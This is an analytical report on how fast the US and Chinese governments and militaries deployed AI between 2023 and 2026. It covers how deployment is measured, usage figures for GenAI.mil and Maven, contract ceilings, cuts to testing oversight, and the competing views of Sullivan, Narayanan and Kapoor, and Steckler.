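# Government and military AI deployment under US–China rivalry, 2023 to 2026

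## What counts as deployment and how its speed can be measured

Between 2023 and late 2026, the United States and China both worked to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces and civilian agencies. The systems range from chatbots that draft office memos to software that finds targets in aerial images and drones that can steer themselves. American officials often describe this effort as a race. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and ordered staff to measure how quickly AI reaches its users. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has used the name Department of War since a 2025 executive order. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), the Pentagon now treats AI adoption itself as an operational race.

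This race rhetoric leaves open how much AI each government deployed and whether the rivalry sped up deployment. The answers depend on what counts as deployment, since officials can announce a system long before anyone uses it, and staff can have accounts they never open.

Much of the US military's AI buying runs through the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon created it in 2022 by merging earlier AI efforts, to supply expertise and shared services to the forces, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA) does central purchasing for the federal government and has negotiated discounted access to products such as ChatGPT. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. The AI plans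 of the State Council, China's cabinet, affect ministries and provincial governments more directly than the PLA.

### Six steps from statement to reliance

| Step | What has happened | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | An official or a company has said that a system is coming | Speeches, strategies, press releases |
| Contract | A government has agreed to pay a supplier | Contract notices, procurement records |
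| Security authorization | An official has approved the software for government networks that hold data of a given sensitivity | Approval documents, agency inventories |
| Access | The intended users can open or operate a working system | Launch notices, delivery to a unit |
| Regular use | Those users turn to it routinely in their real work | Usage logs, surveys |
| Reliance | The organisation has rearranged its work around the system | New procedures, changed staffing, disruption when the system fails |

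Deployment means reaching the access step, so an announcement, an order or a test does not count. Adoption means regular use. Diffusion is the wider spread of a technology through an organisation or an economy, including the changes people must make to how they work in order to benefit from it. The steps do not always happen in this order. For example, a launch can come before the press release, and a supplier may already hold an authorization when it signs a contract.

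Contract figures mislead mainly because the announced value can be far larger than the sum committed. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement under which OpenAI would build prototypes for office work and combat operations. Its announced value of $200 million was a ceiling on what the Pentagon might pay. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, about one per cent of that ceiling. HigherGov, a commercial service that republishes federal contract records, still showed $2.0 million in an entry last modified on 31 March 2026, and the agreement had been extended by a year to June 2027. The sum committed also does not show how much the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models, since a department can pay for the same product through another agreement.

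Federal security approval for software is called an Authorization to Operate. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that assessors judge the software together with the people and procedures around it, for one particular mission. A second unit that wants the same software for another mission currently needs its own authorization, though people assume that one approval covers every use. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise a product as approved while most of the force is still not allowed to use it.

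Nobody has good figures for how long software approval takes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said the process can last as long as two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. That is an upper bound, and he was arguing for automating the paperwork. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. Existing estimates differ partly because people use different start and end points.

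Official definitions can also count authorization as use. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2026) tells civilian agencies to treat an AI use as operational if it is "actively authorized or utilized", so an approved tool that nobody has opened would qualify. The total number of reported uses is an even looser measure of deployment, because it includes pilots, uses still in development and uses that agencies have already retired. FedScoop put the total at about 3,600 for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than a year earlier, with retired uses making up roughly 9 per cent of the entries.

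The gap between access and regular use is easiest to see on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's department-wide chatbot platform for unclassified work. Joint Base San Antonio reported that when the platform opened in December 2025, Hegseth emailed staff to say it was live on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. The email is evidence only of access. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, claimed regular use as well. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes him as saying that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were using AI "every day".

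Three months later another senior official, James Mazol, gave a more modest account. His figures, reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), were that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel (57 per cent) had used the platform at some point, and about half a million (about 17 per cent) seemed to use it nearly every day. Michael had probably mistaken a cumulative count for a daily one. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's count of everyone who had ever logged in. Mazol's half million is still an official's estimate, but it is the most useful of these numbers until the Pentagon publishes its logs with a definition of "user", because he separated frequent users from the rest.

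Reliance is the hardest step to document. Hegseth's Department of War strategy explicitly requires it of an "AI-first" force, which must redesign its procedures as if AI had existed when people first wrote them. Some evidence of reliance comes from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software that combines intelligence and operations data for commanders and helps them find and select targets. Stanley said that operational staff "reconstruct" their existing process around the software (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but this is weak evidence because Stanley heads the office that promotes it. Revised manuals, reassigned posts or an account of what a headquarters did during an outage would be stronger.

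### Calculating a lag

A lag is the time between two dated steps. Suppose an agency announces a translation tool on 10 January, signs the contract on 1 March, obtains security authorization on 29 June and opens the tool to its staff on 29 July. By 26 November half the staff use it every week, which is the threshold the agency had set beforehand for regular use. The lag to access is 200 days from the announcement, 150 from the contract and 30 from the authorization. The lag from announcement to regular use is 320 days.

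All of these numbers are correct, but an official who wanted to look quick would quote the 30. A lag is meaningful only if its start and end points are stated, and two lags are comparable only if those points match. The Pentagon's target starts from a different point. Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, so the count begins with a company's launch rather than a government action. This sensibly separates official delay from the time it takes to invent the product, but the result cannot be compared with a lag measured from contract to access.

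Averages that leave out unfinished projects understate how long deployment takes. If ten projects start on the same day and four reach their users within a year, the mean lag of those four describes only the fastest projects. A fair tally includes the other six, recorded as "more than 365 days so far". The number of users reached also matters, because one office may receive a system long before the rest of the intended force does.

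Even a carefully measured short lag does not show that rivalry shortened it. The product may already have been finished and familiar to its users. Michael said staff took up GenAI.mil quickly because they had been using such tools in their private lives and lacked them only at work. A war may also have sped up adoption. Mazol, who like Michael was not describing a response to China, told Harper's conference audience that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and passed 100,000 after Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, began.

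Attributing faster deployment to rivalry requires a comparison. An analyst could compare similar projects before and after a China-related deadline, or the same chatbot in a military office and in a civilian office with no part in the rivalry. The civilian comparison is imperfect because the same policy covers both offices. The White House's AI Action Plan ties military adoption to keeping American preeminence, and GSA presents its ChatGPT agreement for agencies as support for that plan. Where comparisons fail, documents can help, and the most useful would be an order that sets an earlier deadline and cites China as the reason. Hegseth's unclassified memorandum only partly fits that description. It sets deadlines and refers to a race with "adversaries", but it names no country and attributes the race's pace to commercial innovation in America's private sector.

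### Chatbots, targeting software and autonomous vehicles

Speed also depends on what a government is trying to deploy. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns from text to answer questions, draft, summarise and write code. Once it is approved for the network, an organisation can open it to a million people in a day through a web page, and many of them will know roughly what to type. Pentagon officials worry about limited computing power. Stanley said in September 2026 that the capacity limit would be difficult to overcome and that the department should match the size of its models to the task.

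Image-recognition software for targeting needs more before it can be deployed: live feeds from drones and satellites, examples of the objects it must recognise, and a place on classified networks. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) notes that Maven has been in development since 2017 and has relied mainly on this older, narrower form of AI, adding large language models only recently. According to an intelligence official he cites, image recognition raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. Maven's deployment of AI can therefore be given at least two dates, years apart. Steckler adds that faster processing of targets did not bring strategic success in Iran, which suggests that even heavy reliance on a system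 does not show how valuable it is.

Autonomous vehicles are aircraft, boats or ground machines that navigate and make decisions on board without a human at the controls. They have to be manufactured, and their computers have to fit inside them. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on such small hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Nearly all the drones in Ukraine still depend on a pilot. A unit has access to a vehicle when it has received it along with trained operators and spare parts, so counting user accounts does not measure access. The Pentagon's 2023 Replicator programme was meant to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but had delivered hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Steckler argues that other military AI faces the same obstacles as drones, including institutional inertia. But he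 ranks drones among the hardest cases and calls software-only tools simpler to build and scale, so the pace of a drone programme is a poor guide to that of a chatbot.

### What outsiders can see in each country

Much of the evidence on US deployment is public. It includes contract announcements, records of money committed, and budget requests such as the nearly $30 billion the Pentagon sought for AI computing in fiscal 2027, though a request is not an appropriation. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon, and examined how agencies share what they learn. Officials also volunteer usage figures at conferences, and reporters check some of them. Less information is public where the stakes are highest. OMB exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from the annual inventory, and the speed metrics Hegseth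 ordered go to his deputy in monthly reports.

The public record for China consists mostly of procurement notices, patents and state media reports. A patent shows that someone has claimed an invention, but the military may never have bought it. State media reports can establish that a system exists, but editors who answer to the Party choose what to show, and a filmed exercise reveals little about routine use.

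The procurement notices are more informative, but they also have limits. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. An RFP invites bids, but the buyer may cancel it, receive no usable offer or reject what arrives, so it belongs with public statements rather than contracts. The set includes no classified notices and no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the notices have small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, which the paper interprets as a sign of experimentation and prototyping. It does not count requests by military task because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks. The original notices have since gone offline, and the paper withholds citations to individual documents, so other researchers cannot easily check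 them.

This difference can bias a comparison in either direction. Comparing a six-month schedule in a Chinese RFP with the time an American system took to reach its users sets a plan against a result, and makes China look faster than the evidence allows. The PLA does not publish user numbers, so counting only systems that have them will turn up almost none there and may suggest that it has adopted little. For most Chinese military systems, outsiders know only the date of the request, so they cannot calculate how long deployment took.

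## The view that rivalry overrides the usual delays

Large organisations usually take up new technology slowly because managers prefer methods they know, regulators ask for evidence, and staff need time to change how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at this pace, but they concede that military AI needs a separate analysis. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) provides one. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that the pressures that slow adoption in a company or a hospital are weak in an army, or speed it up. His opening example is the reported use of Anthropic's model Claude in the first American operations against Iran, less than 24 hours after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk.

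### Caution, cost and outside correction

Sullivan argues that uncertainty about AI gives hospitals a reason to wait but pushes armies to adopt it quickly. Hospitals have mature AI tools to choose from, yet doctors tend to stay with familiar methods, partly because they may be liable if they follow software that is not yet standard practice and a patient is harmed. Commanders have different incentives, because even a small gain in speed or precision can matter in a fight, and the enemy may be about to acquire it. Nobody knows how much AI will help, so military planners, who prepare for the worst case, assume that it could help the other side a great deal. Special procurement routes for urgent or secret projects also make it easier for armies to move quickly.

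Orders from senior officials add to the pressure. Under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, budget officials review exercises for "resourcing adjustment" if they make no meaningful use of AI. Sullivan reads this as a penalty for slow units and says the private sector has no equivalent mandate. But he is comparing one hierarchical organisation with a whole economy of independent firms. A chief executive can also order staff to use AI and cut the budget of a division that refuses, though nobody can give that order to every hospital at once.

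The contrast with medicine is also weaker than it seems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that such use has mostly bypassed institutions. The group shares Sullivan's expectation that armed forces will adopt AI early, because it thinks the most aggressive users set the pace. But it also stresses that chatbots fit easily into existing work, which makes adoption easier for doctors as well as soldiers.

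The consequences of mistakes also usually slow deployment. A firm that rushes out a faulty product can lose customers and lawsuits. According to Sullivan, when an armed force makes mistakes, other people bear much of the harm. Taxpayers fund the weapons that never work, and civilians may be killed. He says that AI tools raised the number of targets the Israeli military identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. The law of war requires armed forces to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time, so a longer list of lawful targets can lead to many more civilian deaths even if every strike is legal. In Ukraine, a government-backed programme invites foreign companies to try out weapons at the front, and its head advertises that they need not wait months for testing permits.

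Israel and Ukraine were at war, however, so these cases show how combat affects caution, but not that peacetime rivalry with China has the same effect. Armed forces also bear some of the harm when their systems fail. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that in 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. They argue that operators bypass systems they do not trust. If so, a commander has a selfish reason to want testing, even when ordered to adopt a system.

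The last source of delay Sullivan describes is correction by outsiders. Judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and applicants sue when hiring software discriminates. Military errors are harder to detect because investigators often cannot establish what happened, and analysts tend to see what they expect. Classification keeps records from independent researchers. The state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a court, can block a lawsuit.

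This explains why an army might keep a flawed system longer than a company would, but not why it would get the system sooner. Secrecy can even cause delay. According to Kane and Chaudhry, accrediting a Pentagon computing facility takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years if the facility is classified or complex.

### First movers and fast followers

The argument from competition often assumes that whoever adopts a technology first gains a lasting lead. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that this depends on how quickly other countries can copy the technology. That speed depends on what the technology costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it.

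He expects little first-mover advantage if military AI grows out of commercial AI. Companies spread commercial products across borders, and software travels more easily than hardware once someone has paid to create it. One of his precedents is railways, which let nineteenth-century armies mass their forces quickly. The profits from shipping goods led to dense networks in many countries, so a lasting military advantage was hard to get. An early adopter gains more if the technology has only military uses, requires computing power that few can afford, or is difficult to combine with other weapons. Software that coordinates an entire battle might have only military uses, since no company has an obvious need for it.

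Horowitz nevertheless expects governments to race in both cases, out of fear of being second if AI is hard to copy, and to keep up with rivals if it is easy to copy. Progress in AI is also harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments tend to assume the worst about their rivals. The prediction of a race therefore does not depend on how easily AI can be copied, but for the same reason a race is not evidence that early adopters gain an advantage.

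Militaries that race to adopt a technology can also fail. Horowitz warns that leading militaries often struggle with technology that disrupts their organisation. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals were committed to battleships and at first used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for those ships. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

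By Horowitz's criteria, access to a commercial chatbot should give the Pentagon little lasting lead over China, which has capable models of its own. The lead would have to come from using the models better. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, operational data and integration with command systems. Two executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, have urged the United States to exploit its "first-mover advantage" before adversaries do. But a lead based on current uses would not be hard to copy. According to The Washington Times (2026), the executives admitted in the same report that today's language-model tools mainly help "clever junior staffers" summarise emails and draft memos.

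Horowitz later still believed in the race with China but did not think it had overcome the usual delays. In August 2025, he and Plumb, both former Pentagon officials, wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that adoption would decide the military AI race between the two countries. They also described the Pentagon as caught in a "scaling trap", with impressive pilots that did not spread.

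### The official case for speed

In the Department of War strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated barriers, including those in testing and contracting, as "operational risks". This reverses the usual burden of proof, because an official who wants another test has to justify the delay.

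President Trump made a similar case in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June. He blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption while competitors deployed their own systems, and he ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, so the official position is that fast adoption and assurance are compatible. Critics accept many of the facts behind this case but object to the policy. An article in The Nation (2026) describes a campaign to remove virtually all the controls that normally govern a new technology, which officials present as necessary to stay ahead of China.

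Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. The harm from a delay depends largely on how quickly others can copy the first adopter, the question Horowitz raised. If a late adopter can catch up in months, a few more weeks of testing do little harm unless a war starts in the meantime. If the first adopter's lead lasts for years, the case for accepting faults is much stronger. The official argument is therefore weakest for commercial chatbots, the easiest systems to deploy quickly.

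### What the view predicts

If rivalry overrides the usual delays, an armed force should get from contract to working access sooner than a company or civilian agency that installs a similar product. There is some reason to doubt this. GAO conducted interviews at the Pentagon and four civilian agencies and compiled a single list of obstacles to buying AI, including access to experts, data rights, testing and slow traditional purchasing. This suggests that military buyers face problems similar to those of civilian agencies. But the list gives no durations, so the Pentagon could still clear these obstacles faster.

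The view also predicts penalties for units that do not adopt AI. So far the evidence is mostly orders. Hegseth's strategy requires a budget review, not a cut, and the review applies to exercises and experiments rather than units. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink told leaders that carrying it out "is not optional". An exercise cancelled or a commander passed over for promotion because of a failure to adopt AI would be better evidence.

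If rivalry overrides the usual delays, testing should weaken too, because it takes time. The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational testing office, which oversees whether weapons work as they should, cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The office that oversees responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten authorised posts filled by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles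 to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

It is less clear that rivalry caused the cuts. Hegseth projected $300 million in annual savings and promised gains in lethality, readiness and efficiency, and he could have given those reasons without a Chinese competitor. The testing office also covers weapons of every kind, so cutting it was not specifically an AI policy.

Faster deployment, penalties and weaker testing could all result from causes other than rivalry, such as a war, a budget drive or a secretary enthusiastic about AI. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, suggests an effect more specific to rivalry, in which Chinese advances could speed up American military AI and start a feedback loop. If that is right, the record should show American officials bringing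 deployments forward after Chinese advances and citing those advances as the reason.

### Incentive and capacity

An organisation can have an incentive to adopt AI but lack the means. The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that no statute requires, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it cannot fix shortages. They say the department lacks engineers, computing power, usable data and the means to evaluate new models. They also estimate that a security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, and they cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported a time under six months. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the department still faces delays.

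Other military writers describe the same gap. Myers (2026) reports in *The Army wants its units to use more data* that many Army units are not built to do so. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, argues that American acquisition cannot match China's pace of adaptation, whether or not Washington formally ranks China as the main threat. Sullivan's argument is mostly about removing restraints on adoption, and removing a restraint speeds up adoption only where it was the main obstacle.

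Sullivan's interpretation of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts is also open to doubt. He takes the department's deals with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, worth up to $200 million each, as evidence that it is willing to absorb losses that no business would. But buyers in any field use several suppliers when they cannot tell which product will prove best. The money at risk can also be far below the contract ceiling, as it was with OpenAI.

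Later events showed why a buyer might hedge. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon, after its dispute with Anthropic, increased the number of frontier AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In its June memorandum, the White House warned of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Both came well after the contracts, so they cannot prove what officials intended in 2025. How the Pentagon treats its weakest supplier would be more revealing. If it was hedging, it should move money towards the products that work, whereas if it simply tolerates waste, it will keep paying for all of them.

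Defenders of the view can reply that orders from the top create the missing capacity. Hegseth's strategy gave each part of the department 60 days to submit a plan for hiring AI specialists. Anyone who refuses a data request from the CDAO must justify the refusal within seven days. The White House memorandum adds a training curriculum, a reserve of outside experts and a roadmap for more computing power. Defenders can also cite as precedent a programme to modernise military command centres, described by Plumb and Horowitz, in which senior leaders worked directly with operators and technologists. It produced a minimum working capability in 18 months and reached global deployment six months later. Plumb used to head the office that led the programme, so the account is not neutral, but it suggests that attention from senior leaders can shorten a project.

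Orders can also go unfulfilled. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. It had also failed to set up a testing sandbox and an evaluation team that Congress had authorised, although the deadlines had passed. Even orders that are carried out take time to have an effect. Hegseth's timetable scheduled approval of the hiring plans for April 2026. Kane and Chaudhry say a security clearance takes most of a year, so an engineer hired that month without one would start meaningful work around the beginning of 2027.

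## The view that the delays persist short of a major war

Similar delays occur in civilian life. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They accept that AI models may keep improving quickly, but argue that a better model changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products.

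### Why use spreads more slowly than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people or firms decide to use them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan gives an example from programming in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are the method, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and in the last stage software would be highly personalised.

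Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours of practice. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road. People may also use a new technology only lightly at first. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

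Organisations are usually the slowest to change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, with the phrase "deployment is not diffusion". They report that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after it first offered them. They also dispute that doctors have rushed to rely on AI. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used it, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in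 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The AI Futures Project's figure for clinical decisions, 76 per cent, is so much higher that the two surveys probably counted different things. All of the guide's numbers predate the Pentagon's chatbot platform.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say about the military

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about armed forces. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they "explicitly exclude military AI" from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need deeper study. They think civilian AI resembles nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, since an accident at a power station mainly harms the country that built it. They again exclude military AI from this comparison.

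Sullivan interprets the exclusion as recognition that military AI is an exception to slow diffusion. But Narayanan and Kapoor say only that the military needs its own analysis, without predicting the result.

"AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, said that American rhetoric about a race with China was mostly about developing models, and reported no "corresponding rush to adopt AI haphazardly". The paper was discussing civilian AI, and its remark was out of date as a description of official language by January 2026, when Hegseth's strategy applied the language of a race to adoption.

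The 2025 guide does not discuss the military. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioweapons. An army is a large organisation, so the point probably applies best to small military teams, such as hackers, that can act without changing how anyone else works. The military analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, also expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, which physical logistics do not slow down.

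### Money, reorganisation and the spread of technology

Steckler's August 2026 Carnegie paper provides the kind of separate analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor called for. It builds on two theories of how states gain from new technology.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that cost and reorganisation set the speed of adoption, which implies that even a rich military can adopt slowly. The theory predicts quick uptake of chatbots, because a subscription is cheap and fits into existing office jobs. Small drones are also cheap, but an army that wants to fight with thousands of them needs new units, training and supply lines, and has to decide who commands them. The theory also suggests that rivalry can speed adoption only so far, because fear of China may persuade Congress to spend more, but money alone does not reorganise military units.

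The political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes between inventing a technology and spreading it. He calls judging countries mainly by what they invent the "innovation fallacy". In Steckler's summary of the argument, a state gains a transformative military advantage only if it can spread a technology widely. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on Ding, citing his finding that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread innovations through the economy. Their agreement with Steckler is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

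Ding explains why diffusion matters, but his argument does not imply that diffusion must be slow. A government that accepted it would have a reason to push adoption harder, especially if it believed Steckler's warning that China has invested in the means of diffusion that America and its allies struggle with most. Scharre calls the rivalry an "adoption competition" and thinks organisational culture will decide it. He doubts there is an arms race in spending, because AI is only about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That share may be rising, since the nearly $30 billion requested for AI computing in fiscal 2027 would alone be about 2 per cent of the proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget.

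### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler served as an aviation officer in the US Army and now works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He draws on that service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities. His endnotes cite seven interviewees, six of whom he spoke to in October 2025. He uses autonomous drones as his case study because they expose bureaucratic, cultural and organisational problems that will also affect other military AI.

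Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping groups and considers how a total war with a peer such as China would affect them. His examples illustrate well how a delay comes about, but they cannot show how common such delays are, because he chose them to illustrate barriers and did not sample projects or calculate a typical lag.

| Barrier | Example | Expected effect of a total war with a peer |
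|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | US Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre dismissed calls for more drones, warning that they could take away from crewed aircraft | Resistance would continue at first, then give way |
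| Bureaucratic processes | Under Replicator, one office managed the Switchblade drone's airframe and another its munition | Procedures would speed up quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | These would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Builders of uncrewed boats compete with AI data centres for the same Caterpillar engines | Output would rise, but high labour costs and missing components would still limit it |
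| Testing and evaluation | The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and cleared it for operations in 2019 | Testing would be faster, but commanders would still insist on minimum safety |
| Integration | An Army course on small drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to be minimally effective | Fitting new systems into units would stay difficult, however urgent the need |
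| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s reported waiting up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals would be quicker, but people would still authorise the use of force |

Steckler's most detailed case comes from his own branch. In 2006 an Army aviation brigade in Iraq paired Apache attack helicopters with drones from a task force called ODIN. The brigade's commander said this raised the rate of successful missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The task force experimented constantly and upgraded its equipment as it went. When the Army took up the idea again in 2014, it chose the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, and treated it as an accessory for helicopter pilots. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left theirs behind when they deployed to combat zones.

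The Army nevertheless kept the pairing until 2025. Officers who reported success did well, and junior leaders had few ways to say that the idea was failing. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the programme. Steckler concludes that the military resists new methods but is slow to admit when one it has adopted does not work. The Shadow was a clear case of deployment without lasting adoption, because units had the drones and trained crews but chose other equipment when it mattered. It also complicates the idea that competition makes armies learn quickly. The Army did not spread the methods of the 2006 experiment, even though the experiment took place in a war and apparently worked.

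### How much a war would change

Steckler mainly argues that the speed of adoption depends on the scale of the threat. He expects all eight barriers to slow adoption in peacetime or a limited war. He thinks a total war against a peer would lower most of them, because leaders would accept more risk and opponents of change would lose influence. His main contemporary example is Ukraine, which took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before 2022 and has since cut this to as little as two weeks in some cases. One Ukrainian soldier told him that units stop using equipment that fails. This works for cheap drones with human pilots, but an air force cannot casually discard an expensive autonomous aircraft.

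His other examples are of problems that urgency did not fix. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before it had finished testing, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. In Iraq, troops urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Washington agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. The first arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. This example is weaker than the others because the wait also depended on the governments supplying the aircraft.

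No peer powers fought a total war between 2023 and 2026, so evidence from those years can test only the half of Steckler's claim that concerns conditions short of one. His distinction between total war and smaller conflicts is also not that sharp. The war with Iran was a limited one for the United States, yet the number of people using the Maven Smart System roughly doubled after it began. If a limited war can speed up the adoption of targeting software that much, the size of the conflict may matter less than whether the software was ready when fighting started.

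Steckler does think rivalry has some effect in peacetime. He writes that competition with China, together with the war in Ukraine, increased the political will to adopt new technology. Both chambers of Congress put forward bills to speed up military buying, and parts of them became law in the defence act for fiscal 2026. By his account, rivalry has already weakened one of the eight barriers, at least as it applies to buying rules, and he disagrees with Sullivan mostly about the other seven.

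### Quick access and slow reorganisation

If this view is right, staff should get office software quickly, as they did with GenAI.mil. But the same should happen if rivalry overrides the usual delays, so the chatbot's quick launch does little to show which view is right.

Weapons and doctrine (the official guidance on how forces fight) provide a better test of the view, which predicts slow change there. Units would receive AI tools years before the Army rewrote its manuals, created new career paths or changed who commands whom. Steckler's humorous example is the Army's fitness test. The Army began work on a replacement in 2013, made one official in 2022, then revised it again and settled on the current version in June 2025. If AI had substantially changed how American brigades organise and train within a year or two of its arrival, without a major war, that would be strong evidence against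 his view.

The view also predicts missed deadlines, which are easy to find but hard to interpret. Suppose a project would normally take six years, but a secretary worried about China demands it in two and it arrives in three. It has missed its deadline but taken half the usual time. To show that the delays persisted, an analyst would need to know how long similar projects took before the deadline.

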